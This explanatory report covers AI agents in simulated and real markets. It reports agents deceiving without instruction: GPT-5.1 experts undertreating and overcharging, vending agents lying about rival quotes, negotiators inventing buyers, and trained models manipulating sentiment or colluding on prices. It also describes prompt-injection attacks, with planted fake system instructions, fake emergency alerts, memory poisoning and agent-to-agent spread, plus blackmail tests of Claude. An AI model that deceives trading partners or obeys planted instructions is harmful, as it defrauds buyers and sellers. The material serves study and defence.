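The seller of such a service can cheat by undertreating, which means selling a cheap fix that doesn't solve the problem. It can also overtreat, by selling an expensive fix for a small problem, or overcharge, by doing the cheap work and billing for the expensive work.

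Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied these frauds in markets where GPT-5.1 agents played four experts and four buyers. Each buyer has either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and solves only small problems. The expensive one costs $6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who doesn't go to an expert gets $1.60. Each expert posts a price for each treatment, learns which problem each buyer has, and decides which treatment to provide and what to charge.

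Honest treatment costs $4 on average and creates a gain of $6 per buyer. But an expert that cares only about money will give every buyer the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The cheap treatment solves the buyer's problem half the time, which is worth $5 on average, so the buyer should not buy if the higher price is above $3.40.

The researchers ran 50 one-time markets for each combination of rules and instructions to the experts. With no rules against cheating, the results were:

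| What experts were told to care about | Average prices (cheap, expensive) | Did buyers come? | What experts planned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | $5, $8 | Never | Always undertreat and overcharge |
| Their own payoff | $5, $7 | Never | Always undertreat and overcharge |
| Fairness between expert and buyer | $4, $8 | Never | Mostly treat honestly, sometimes overtreat |
| The total payoff of both | $2, $6 | Almost always | Treat honestly |

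Buyers were right to avoid the experts in the first two rows, because a buyer who paid $8 and always got the cheap treatment would lose $3 on average. But buyers also avoided the fair-minded experts, from whom they would have gained about $4. Similarly, in Akerlof's used-car market, honest sellers lose business because buyers can't recognize them.

A liability rule, which forced experts to solve the buyer's problem, brought every buyer into the market. The experts with no particular goal and the selfish ones then charged $8 for either treatment, so a buyer gained $2 and an expert about $4. Theory predicts that competition would push the price down to $5. The rule ended the waste from unsolved problems but left the experts with most of the gain. Such a rule is also hard to apply to many real services, because customers often can't prove that an expert cheated them.

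### Buyers that only watched the price

Another rule let buyers see which treatment they received, so experts could no longer overcharge. This should also help buyers predict fraud, because an expert prefers whichever treatment earns it more. The experts with no particular goal charged $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, making a profit of $2 on the cheap one and $1 on the expensive one. A buyer could work out that such an expert would always choose the cheap treatment. Every buyer still came, even though that choice would leave them with an average gain of $1, less than the $1.60 for staying home.

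The selfish experts charged $5 and $9. They earned $3 either way, so they had no reason to cheat, yet no buyer came. But these experts planned to cheat too, so the buyers avoided a bad deal, probably because of the high prices rather than because they understood the experts' incentives.

The same agents then traded for 16 rounds. Prices fell quickly, and from the fourth round almost all buyers visited an expert, even in markets with selfish experts. The selfish experts kept undertreating nearly every buyer with a big problem. In markets where buyers could recognize experts from earlier rounds, they paid selfish experts an average of $4.11, well above the $3.40 at which buyers do better by not visiting one. The four buyers earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds, but would have earned $102 if they had never taken part.

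The buyers stayed exploitable because they responded to a low price and didn't punish experts for cheating. Experts who keep their customers after cheating them have no reason to stop. Competition affected the price, which buyers could see, but the quality of treatment stayed poor.

Human experts also cheat in this game. In an earlier experiment, they undertreated 73% of buyers with big problems and overcharged in 79% of the cases where they could. The agents' behavior depended much more on their instructions. The results below are from 16-round markets in which buyers couldn't recognize experts from one round to the next.

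| What experts were told to care about | Undertreated | Overcharged | Expert's profit per round | Same, if buyers see the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Nearly 100% | 62% | $2.04 | $0.69 |
| Their own payoff | 100% | 99% | $1.31 | $0.54 |
| Fairness | 2% | 4% | −$0.01 | $0.85 |
| Total payoff | 6% | 7% | −$0.82 | $0.31 |

Adding one sentence about fairness to the experts' instructions nearly eliminated undertreatment. But without any rules, the fair-minded experts charged too little to make a profit, and few firms would tell their agent to work at a loss. When buyers could see the treatment, fair-minded experts earned more than selfish ones, which might give firms a commercial reason to prefer them. However, all four experts in each market had the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether one selfish expert could take customers from three fair-minded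 ones.

Letting buyers recognize experts had no consistent effect. It raised buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when experts had no particular goal, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when experts were selfish. The agents' behavior probably can't explain such a large drop. Selfish experts undertreated everyone whether or not buyers could recognize them, and average prices differed by only 16 cents, so the buyers who earned more may have had more small problems.

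The instructions may also have encouraged cheating. They called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", asked for a strategy and said that the experts had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. An agent could reasonably interpret this as a game in which undertreatment is allowed. An agent instructed to repair cars or give medical advice might be more honest. The results also come from a single model, which newer ones have since replaced.

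### One seller with nine names

The GPT-5.1 experts cheated with a fixed identity or with none. In "The Lemon Market", the second experiment in Agent Bazaar, Karten and colleagues let a dishonest seller use many identities, a tactic called a Sybil attack.

Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest principal runs three, six or nine of the sellers. Its cars are all in poor condition, but it advertises them as better and varies the writing style so that its listings seem to come from different people. In each round, a buyer sees up to five listings with their prices and the sellers' reputations, and can buy at most one car. Each buyer remembers its last ten purchases but cannot see sellers' names.

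After each purchase, the buyer can vote the seller up or down, depending on whether the description was accurate. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When one of the dishonest identities falls below 0.3, the principal replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8. Once an identity has ten votes, it falls below 0.3 only if at least eight of the last ten are downvotes, so it can cheat several buyers before the principal replaces it.

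A car is worth $50,000 multiplied by its true quality, which ranges from 0.1 to 1, and the buyer gains that value minus the price. Suppose every car costs $45,000. An honest seller's car in mint condition is worth $50,000, so the buyer gains $5,000. A dishonest seller's car is worth $5,000, so the buyer loses $40,000. One such purchase cancels the gains from eight honest ones, so buyers as a group lose money if more than one purchase in nine is fraudulent.

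Buyers using three frontier models avoided most of the bad cars:

| | 3 dishonest identities of 12 | 9 dishonest identities of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent share of sellers' revenue | Below 5% | 10% to 17% |
| Attempted purchases per round | About 10 | About 6 |

Nine identities made up three quarters of the sellers but took at most about a sixth of the revenue. The market still suffered because buyers bought fewer cars. Karten and colleagues attribute this drop to buyers becoming more suspicious. Part of it could simply be that the number of honest sellers fell from nine to three, which left buyers with fewer good cars to choose from.

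Buyers often ignored reputation, even though it was a useful clue. Honest sellers' reputations stayed nearly perfect, while those of the dishonest identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer that refused any seller below 0.7 would have avoided many of the dishonest identities, but it would still have trusted each new one at first, because new identities started at 0.8. A cutoff of 0.9 would have excluded new dishonest identities, along with any honest seller that was new to the market.

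Karten and colleagues then tested skeptical buyers, who were told that some sellers misrepresent their cars. These buyers had to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, check the seller's reputation and look for patterns across listings. With six dishonest identities and buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, the added skepticism cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30%. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even, and they bought about as many cars as before.

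The price check can catch a car advertised as mint but priced at $20,000. It misses a seller that lies about the car's condition and asks the normal price for a mint car. Buyers then have only reputation and their own experience to rely on.

The researchers told the dishonest seller to deceive, so the experiment measures how well buyers defend themselves, not how often sellers cheat. They also ran each condition only three times.

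### False credentials and planted instructions

A fraudulent seller may need only one name if it can make that name look trustworthy. Microsoft tested this in its simulated market by adding false text to one business's description. Some versions contained made-up awards and certifications, made-up customers and reviews, or warnings that competitors were unsafe. Others used prompt injection. The basic form was text made to look like a system instruction to choose that business, and the stronger form was made to look like an emergency alert against its competitors.

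| Buyer's model | Invented awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger form when buying from restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after invented awards or reviews | Often all payments |

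A seventh model, Qwen3-14b, completed so few purchases that its results reveal little about manipulation.

GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4.1 from the same company, so an agent's developer is a poor guide to its safety. The attacks were also fixed in advance. A real fraudster could revise its text after each failure, so an agent that resisted these attacks could still be defrauded.

In tests of newer models, false claims still work on many agents. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on 6,156 shopping trips by nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

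In another test, researchers put an invented company among five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). Two recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.

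This caution can also exclude honest new companies, because they too may be impossible to verify. ConsumerAffairs describes a second study, of 11,573 AI answers in 15 industries, in which 85% of recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five. Recommending unfamiliar names helps small businesses, but it also helps fraudsters who use invented names.

Mao and colleagues point out that attackers can plant instructions in news stories, cryptocurrency token names and negotiation messages, as well as in sellers' descriptions. If an agent saves the instructions in its long-term memory, they can influence later purchases even after the original text is gone. An attacker who compromises a tool can cheat an agent without planting instructions, by making the tool report a false price that the agent has no reason to doubt.

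Planted instructions can also spread from agent to agent. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment called Prompt Infection, in which a compromised agent included the malicious instruction in its own messages, and agents that read these messages passed it on. If each compromised agent writes to three others and the attack works half the time, each compromises 1.5 more on average. Starting from one agent, the tenth wave of messages then compromises about 58 new ones. If the attack works only a fifth of the time, each compromised agent adds 0.6 on average and the spread dies out. A defense can therefore stop an outbreak without blocking every attack, although it won't protect the first victims.

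Mao and colleagues identify 12 ways an attack on one part of an agent system can cause harm in another. In one, a dishonest seller colludes with the agent that decides whether the work is good enough to release the buyer's payment. The researchers call this one more speculative than most because few sources support it directly. Some of the direct evidence for the others comes from laboratory demonstrations, so the list describes attacks that could happen without measuring how common they are.

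### Fake shops in real recommendations

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory is of human fraudsters deceiving AI assistants. CBS News warned shoppers before Black Friday 2026 that AI agents often can't tell copies of online stores from the real ones. Such warnings draw on figures from Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were.

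Podqi examined 6,795 chatbot answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives the results for about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers, some posed as retailers that had closed, and others sold knockoffs.

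Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each assistant gave a third of the answers, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one. The problem was worst for smaller brands, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to lead to a risky site.

Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports a higher figure from Podqi, which found that more than 18% of answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. The figure may be higher because it includes invalid sites, which could be out of date rather than fraudulent. In one case, Perplexity described a copy of the clothing brand Stussy's store as the brand's official website and recommended it for "guaranteed authentic items".

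Podqi tested assistants that recommend shops to people, who can still look at a site before entering their card details, so these numbers don't measure fraud against agents that make payments. Some risky sites may also deliver knockoffs rather than nothing, and Podqi's business depends on companies worrying about fakes. Still, the results suggest what could happen if an agent went straight from the recommendation to the payment.

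After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley ceased to be an independent company, scammers built copies of its website, which appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that the fake stores exposed some users to fraud and the theft of payment details. Researchers suspect that the scammers planted material online to get AI models to recommend their pages.

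A recently closed brand is convenient for scammers to imitate because people and language models still treat it as a real shop, and there may no longer be a working official site to compete with the copy. The retailer Next, which had bought the copied brand, said it was working to have the copies taken down, according to TechSpot. A ChatGPT spokesperson said the company had removed the sites from its search index. Removal protects later shoppers from those sites, but the same scammers can put up new copies.

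Agents could catch some of these copies with simple checks. Focal News lists warning signs such as a slightly altered web address, a missing phone number and a very low price. An agent could compare the address with the brand's known one in a fraction of a second. It may have more trouble confirming a small brand's correct address, especially if it relies on search results that scammers have filled with copies.

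The brothers who baited sandwich bots in crypto trading showed that people can trap automated traders, though a judge acquitted them of fraud. Those bots followed fairly predictable rules, so the case is little evidence of whether language models would notice such a trap.

### Fraudsters who use AI

Scammers also use AI to make fake online stores. Spokeo, a company that aggregates personal data, found 65 stores that imitated 60 brands as of mid-November 2026, according to Focal News. The stores copied the brands' logos, product pictures and descriptions. Building such a store once took days or weeks, but now takes hours, or minutes according to Microsoft's research.

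This is good evidence that AI has made fake stores cheaper to set up. It is weaker evidence that agents carry out fraud themselves, because a person can use AI to build a website and still run the rest of the scam by hand. Spokeo's count of 65 includes only the stores it found, so it doesn't show how common these stores are.

"The Lemon Market" describes a case closer to fraud by an agent, since one program manages all the false sellers and writes their listings. A human fraudster could do this, but would need time to write nine sets of listings in different styles and keep track of nine reputations. Software does this at little extra cost, so a scheme could be profitable even if each identity cheats only a few buyers.

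Such a scheme could work on a platform like Virtuals, where agents have traded without escrow or verification. Mao and colleagues note that an attacker with several identities could also trade with itself to make a service look popular. The public record lists wallet addresses but not who controls them, so the seller could control the accounts of ten apparent customers.

### Agents that cheat without being told

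An agent could also deceive on its own initiative, even if its owner is honest. The default GPT-5.1 experts did so, though nobody told them to maximize profit or cheat. Agents in Andon Labs' vending-machine tests lied to suppliers about rival quotes, and negotiating agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments threatened to go to buyers who didn't exist.

The behavior appeared in experiments with different tasks and models from several developers, so the design of one test can't explain it. How often it occurs in ordinary trade is much less certain, because the vending-machine agents and the negotiators were competing for a measurable result, and the experts' instructions made their work look like a game.

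Real cases of fraud would be hard to recognize. Andon Labs could identify lies because it had the agents' records and reasoning. A real supplier sees only an email quoting a lower price, which could be a lie, a mistake or the truth. A patient who recovers after an expensive treatment has even less evidence of fraud, so a lack of complaints about AI experts would only weakly suggest that they are honest.

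## Can agents be trained to trade honestly?

Training that rewards sales or profit can teach agents to deceive, even if nobody intends it. Training can also reward better conduct, but an honest agent may have to compete with dishonest ones.

### Training that rewards sales

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to win customers. Each model read the description of an electronics product and wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who each read both pitches and chose one. The simpler of two training methods discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. The other method also trained the model to predict what customers thought of each pitch.

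The trained models then wrote pitches for 1,024 new products and competed against their untrained versions. To measure deception, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each pitch with the product description and look for anything that US law would probably treat as an unfair or deceptive practice. When the researchers labeled 20 pitches by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 18.

| Model and training method | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive pitches before | Deceptive pitches after |
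|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, plus customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, plus customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

The 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deception in the paper's headline result come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from about 23 deceptive pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the whole difference came from one of those checks. The evidence that deception rose is stronger than the evidence for how much it rose. Deception increased in all four rows of the table and in all four rows of a second experiment, in which the customers had ages and incomes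 instead of life stories. The largest increase in the second experiment was from 2.44% to 3.58%.

The models were instructed to stay true to the product description both before and after training, but this didn't prevent the increase. All the tests included the instruction, so they don't show how much worse the models would have been without it.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices. El and Zou point out that if AI agents do the buying, a seller can train on simulated customers that closely resemble its real ones.

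### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A program can learn to manipulate others without being told that it is communicating with them. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a trading program that chose two numbers about every 30 seconds. The first was how many shares to buy or sell. The second set the tone of a social media post that a language model then wrote about the stock. The program's only goal was to increase the value of its holdings, and it had no information about what either number did. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone.

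The program learned to choose tones for its posts that pushed the other trader in a direction profitable for the program. Posting raised its average profit by 50%, from about $533 a day to $803. The other trader's average loss grew by 14%, from about $17 to $20, so most of the program's extra profit didn't come from the trader it misled.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Byrd tested the program on the same hour of trading it had trained on, and for most stocks the results varied by well over $1,000 from trial to trial. The other trader also followed a fixed rule, so it couldn't learn to ignore misleading posts. But similar programs have discovered other kinds of manipulation. Byrd had earlier found that such a program could learn spoofing by itself. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), a program that had to start and finish with no shares learned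 to profit by moving the price, without knowing the formula linking prices to trades.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found a similar problem in bargaining. They trained Qwen3-8B to capture as much as possible of the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. GPT-5.2 then rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest).

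Training the seller raised the price by 35% to 47% of the gain from trade and lowered the seller's honesty by up to 0.72 points. Training the buyer lowered the price by 45% of the gain and the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points. If a bag of rice is worth $1 to the seller and $2 to the buyer, the gain is $1, so these price changes are 35 to 47 cents. In one version, trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

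The lies may not have caused all of this. In one comparison, the trained and untrained agents wrote nearly identical, bland messages, but the trained agents made more aggressive offers. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides against itself, it also reached fewer deals, which reduced the total gain by up to 14% of the amount available.

### Training an agent to keep a market stable

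Karten and colleagues used similar methods to reward conduct that keeps a market working. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, as a seller in "The Crash" and as a buyer in "The Lemon Market".

The model first studied 500 examples of correctly formatted decisions. As a seller, it then played rounds of 32 simulated markets, each with five firms and lasting 32 days. Its opponents ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so they never learned. After each round, the training made decisions that had led to good results more likely and others less likely. It did this by reducing

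loss = −A × log π + 0.2 × (log π − log π₀)²,

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to what it did, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and A measures how much better than expected the result was. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If training doubles or halves a probability, the penalty is about 0.10. Without the square, the penalty became a reward whenever training made something less likely, and the model stopped working properly.

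The difficulty increased as the model improved. At first, all five firms in each market were stabilizing firms, which were told not to follow price cuts. Once more than 60% of firms survived, some markets had only four. The minimum fell to three once survival passed 75%, and to one once it passed 85%. The 27 rounds took about a day.

The trained buyer shopped alongside 11 untrained ones. Its reward was weighted 40% on detecting dishonest sellers, 30% on its own gains and 30% on the health of the market. As it improved, the number of dishonest identities among the twelve sellers rose from three to about seven.

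| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that survived in "The Crash" | 21% | 87% |
| Survival of firms without stabilizing instructions | 0% | 68% |
| Dishonest sellers that the buyer detected | 88% | 92% |
| Economic Alignment Score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Training improved the seller much more than the buyer, which was already good at detecting fraud. Firms without stabilizing instructions also benefited, because the trained seller no longer pulled prices down.

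### What the score rewards

The Economic Alignment Score in the last row combines results from both markets:

score = ¼ × [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − f) + m + p].

The first part measures stability, where b is the share of firms that go bankrupt and v is how much prices fluctuate. The second measures integrity, where d is the share of dishonest sellers that buyers detect and f is the rate of fraudulent purchases. The third, m, is the market's survival rate, and the fourth, p, is the agents' profit. Karten and colleagues scale each part relative to the best model they tested.

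The trained model ranked first of 20. Hermes 3, a model 45 times as large, scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Model size was a poor predictor of the score, since Mistral 7B scored 0.57 and the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 only 0.18. But only the trained model had practiced in the two markets that the score covers, so the ranking shows that targeted practice works but doesn't show that a small model trades more responsibly in general.

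The score also ignores what buyers pay. Its third part measures whether the market survives, although Karten and colleagues call it "welfare". Suppose two groups of firms both have stable prices, no bankruptcies and an integrity score of 0.8. One group competes and earns a profit score of 0.2, while the other runs a cartel and earns 1. The competitors score (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.75, and the cartel scores 0.95.

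In training, the average price settled near $2.00, about 50% more than five equal firms need to cover their costs.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* gives a reason to take the risk of collusion seriously. The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different rivals, then paired it with a copy of itself. To test for collusion, they duplicated a running market, forced one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared the rival's behavior in the two markets.

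| Rival during training | What the model learned | Profit against its copy (competitive profit = 1) | Response to a price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | A fixed markup | About 1 | None |
| A seller that copies the model's last price | To keep its price high | 1.50 | None |
| A seller that often undercuts | To copy its rival's price | 1.49 | Matches the cut |

The last two rows look the same to a customer, who pays about twice the cost in both. In the second row, a seller could profit by undercutting the other, but neither tries it. In the third, price matching can make undercutting unprofitable, as in a real cartel. It did so in only four of nine runs, and small cuts were still profitable. But the model had learned to match prices only because doing so earned it more against a cheat.

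Karten and colleagues' stabilizing instructions tell firms not to follow price cuts, so they don't teach this kind of retaliation. The result could still resemble the second row if every firm used the same trained model and none undercut the others. Forcing one firm to lower its price would test for retaliation. Adding buyers' savings to the score would remove much of the reward for overcharging.

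### New markets and new opponents

A frozen opponent can't learn to exploit weaknesses in the trained model. If the trained firm never charges less than, say, $1.40, a rival that learns could start charging $1.39 and win every buyer who sees both prices. A fraudster could also learn to write listings that the trained buyer trusts. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their model against opponents that keep adapting.

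Evidence from outside markets suggests that narrow training may not carry over well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used tests that put an AI in a fictional dilemma where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these ways in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

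Training Claude on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well as training it on test-like cases and took far less data, even though the conversations looked quite unlike the test. It also improved Claude's behavior more in a broader audit.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

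These experiments are indirect evidence because they didn't involve trade. They suggest that rewarding an agent for high scores in two simulated markets may teach it only how to act in those markets, while explaining why a false claim harms a buyer could help it trade honestly in markets it has never seen. Combining the two might work best, as it did for Kutasov and colleagues, whose improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether such improvements would last if a shop retrained the model to maximize sales.

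### Would honest agents lose business?

If honest agents earn less, sellers have a reason not to use them. El and Zou's results suggest that the difference could be small. The trained Llama won 55.9% of its contests, and GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of its pitches as deceptive. Even if every flagged pitch had won and its honest replacement would have lost, the model would still have won 53.3%. Unless GPT-4o missed many deceptive pitches, most of the gain came from better writing.

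Many lies may earn nothing. GPT-6 Astra had the best vending-machine balance of its time without lying, and misconduct in Pan and colleagues' negotiations was unrelated to payouts. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' tests of untrained models, agents that knew the other side's limit often misled that side but still got less than half of the gain. The models in those tests also differed in honesty but hardly at all in earnings. This is weak evidence of how honesty affects earnings, because each model bargained against a copy of itself, so any gain one copy made by lying was a loss for the other.

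Experiments that mix honest and dishonest agents are more informative. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based on the bidders' claims, which it could not check. The bidders then reviewed the result and rewrote their strategies. With no guidance about honesty, GPT-5 raised its win rate from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%.

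Agents that the researchers steered toward honesty could also win, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract this way. But honesty-guided strategies learned in one scenario carried over less well than deceptive ones to nine new scenarios. Qwen's deceptive strategy won in all nine, while its honesty-guided one won in 67%. Some honesty-guided agents still used deception in around 40% of their turns, so the experiment compares more deceptive agents with less deceptive ones. It also gave bidders no lasting reputation, so lying could not hurt them later.

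"The Lemon Market" studied a market with reputations, where honest sellers did better individually than dishonest ones. Even with nine dishonest identities in the market, each of the three honest sellers took about 28% of revenue, and each dishonest identity took less than 2%. However, one principal collected the money from all nine. If an honest seller keeps 10% of the price as profit, and the principal keeps 89% by selling a $5,000 car for $45,000, then out of every $100 in market revenue each honest seller earns about $2.80 and the principal about $15.

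More generally, if a lie adds g dollars to a sale, the chance of being caught is q, and a seller who is caught loses L dollars in fines and future business, honesty pays when

q × L ≥ g.

If a lie earns a seller an extra $3 and buyers catch one lie in ten, getting caught must cost the seller at least $30 to remove the incentive to lie. A shop that earns $5 on each honest sale would have to lose six future sales. Honesty needs some other support when sellers can return under a new name and lose almost nothing, or when buyers almost never catch a lie, as with patients who can't judge a treatment.

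Buyers' agents can help by checking claims. Suppose two sellers earn the same profit per sale, and the dishonest one wins 56% of the buyers who don't check. If a share c of buyers check and always choose the honest seller, that seller wins c + 0.44 × (1 − c) of all buyers. This reaches half when c is about 11%, so a minority of careful buyers could be enough to protect honest sellers. More buyers would have to check if the lie also raised the profit on each sale.

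Honesty is harder to sustain when sellers are struggling. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared markets where sellers staked only their reputations with markets where they also put down warrants. With warrants, deception nearly disappeared among sellers facing higher platform fees or a debt crisis. Warrants worked least well when pressure cut directly into profit margins, because honest sellers then had less to lose by cheating. A price war could therefore lead previously honest agents to commit fraud.

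Training affects only the agents that somebody chooses to train. A seller that loses customers to dishonest rivals can switch to another model or retrain its own, and AI companies may not stop it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's service rejected their election material but accepted their sales material. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on diagnosing or changing dishonest models and neglected the incentives that a marketplace's operator controls. If the operator makes lying unprofitable, it doesn't have to depend on each seller's choice of model.

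## Which market rules limit crashes, races and fraud?

A market's operator can limit the damage agents do without controlling how anyone trains them. Stock exchanges have decades of experience with rules against crashes, including in several emergencies. Evidence on rules against fraud between AI agents comes almost entirely from simulations.

### Halting the whole market

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too far. US exchanges adopted the first ones in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a single day. They did not trigger in the Flash Crash of 2010, because by then they required a 10% fall and the Dow fell about 9%. Under the current rule, which dates from 2012, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

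A halt gives people time to find mistakes and place new orders to buy. It also interrupts feedback loops like the one in 2010.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread:

| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
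| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the market-wide trading halts seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. All of the more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quoted prices then became steadier.

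The group consisted of exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was largely judging its members' own rule. Three of the four halts also came in the first minutes of the trading day, after which prices tend to settle anyway. The index fell further after every halt, which doesn't show that the halts failed, because the pandemic was real bad news that a pause couldn't change. A pause is likely to help more in a crash like the one in 2010, which no news explained.

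### Can a coming halt hasten selling?

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. Suppose a fund could save 1% by waiting for a better price, but would lose 5% if a halt kept it from selling until the next day. It should wait only if the chance of such a halt is below one in six. Above that, the fund sells immediately, which pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt and gives other funds a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect.

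In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modeled a market with a circuit breaker and found that price swings and trading increase sharply as a trading halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. Their market data supported this. In the model, the circuit breaker also generally lowered prices, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Chen works.

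In January 2016, a new rule in China stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The market triggered both halts on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the rule the next day. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilize the market.

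Evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the US halts. The MWCB Working Group reported that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% halt threshold, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. Two days can't rule out a magnet effect, and both groups represent exchanges.

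These findings may all be right, because the rules differed. China's two triggers were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. Something similar happened under an earlier US rule on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped after a 4.5% fall, resumed, and closed for the day 24 minutes later, when the fall reached about 7%. The current US triggers of 7% and 13% are further apart, and each halts trading for only 15 minutes, which gives traders less reason to panic.

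### Price bands and checks on orders

A market-wide halt doesn't help when a single share crashes. Limit Up-Limit Down, a 2012 rule described in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, prevents trades in a share outside a band around its recent average price. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture's shares, which fell from $39.98 to one cent in 2010, could not at first have traded below about $38.

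Because the band follows the recent price, it slows a runaway price but doesn't cap it. The price of the $23.7 million book about flies rose by about 27% a day. If a band had limited the rise to 20% a day, a $100 book rising at that limit would still have cost $1.3 million after 52 days. A band works only if someone uses the extra time to find the problem.

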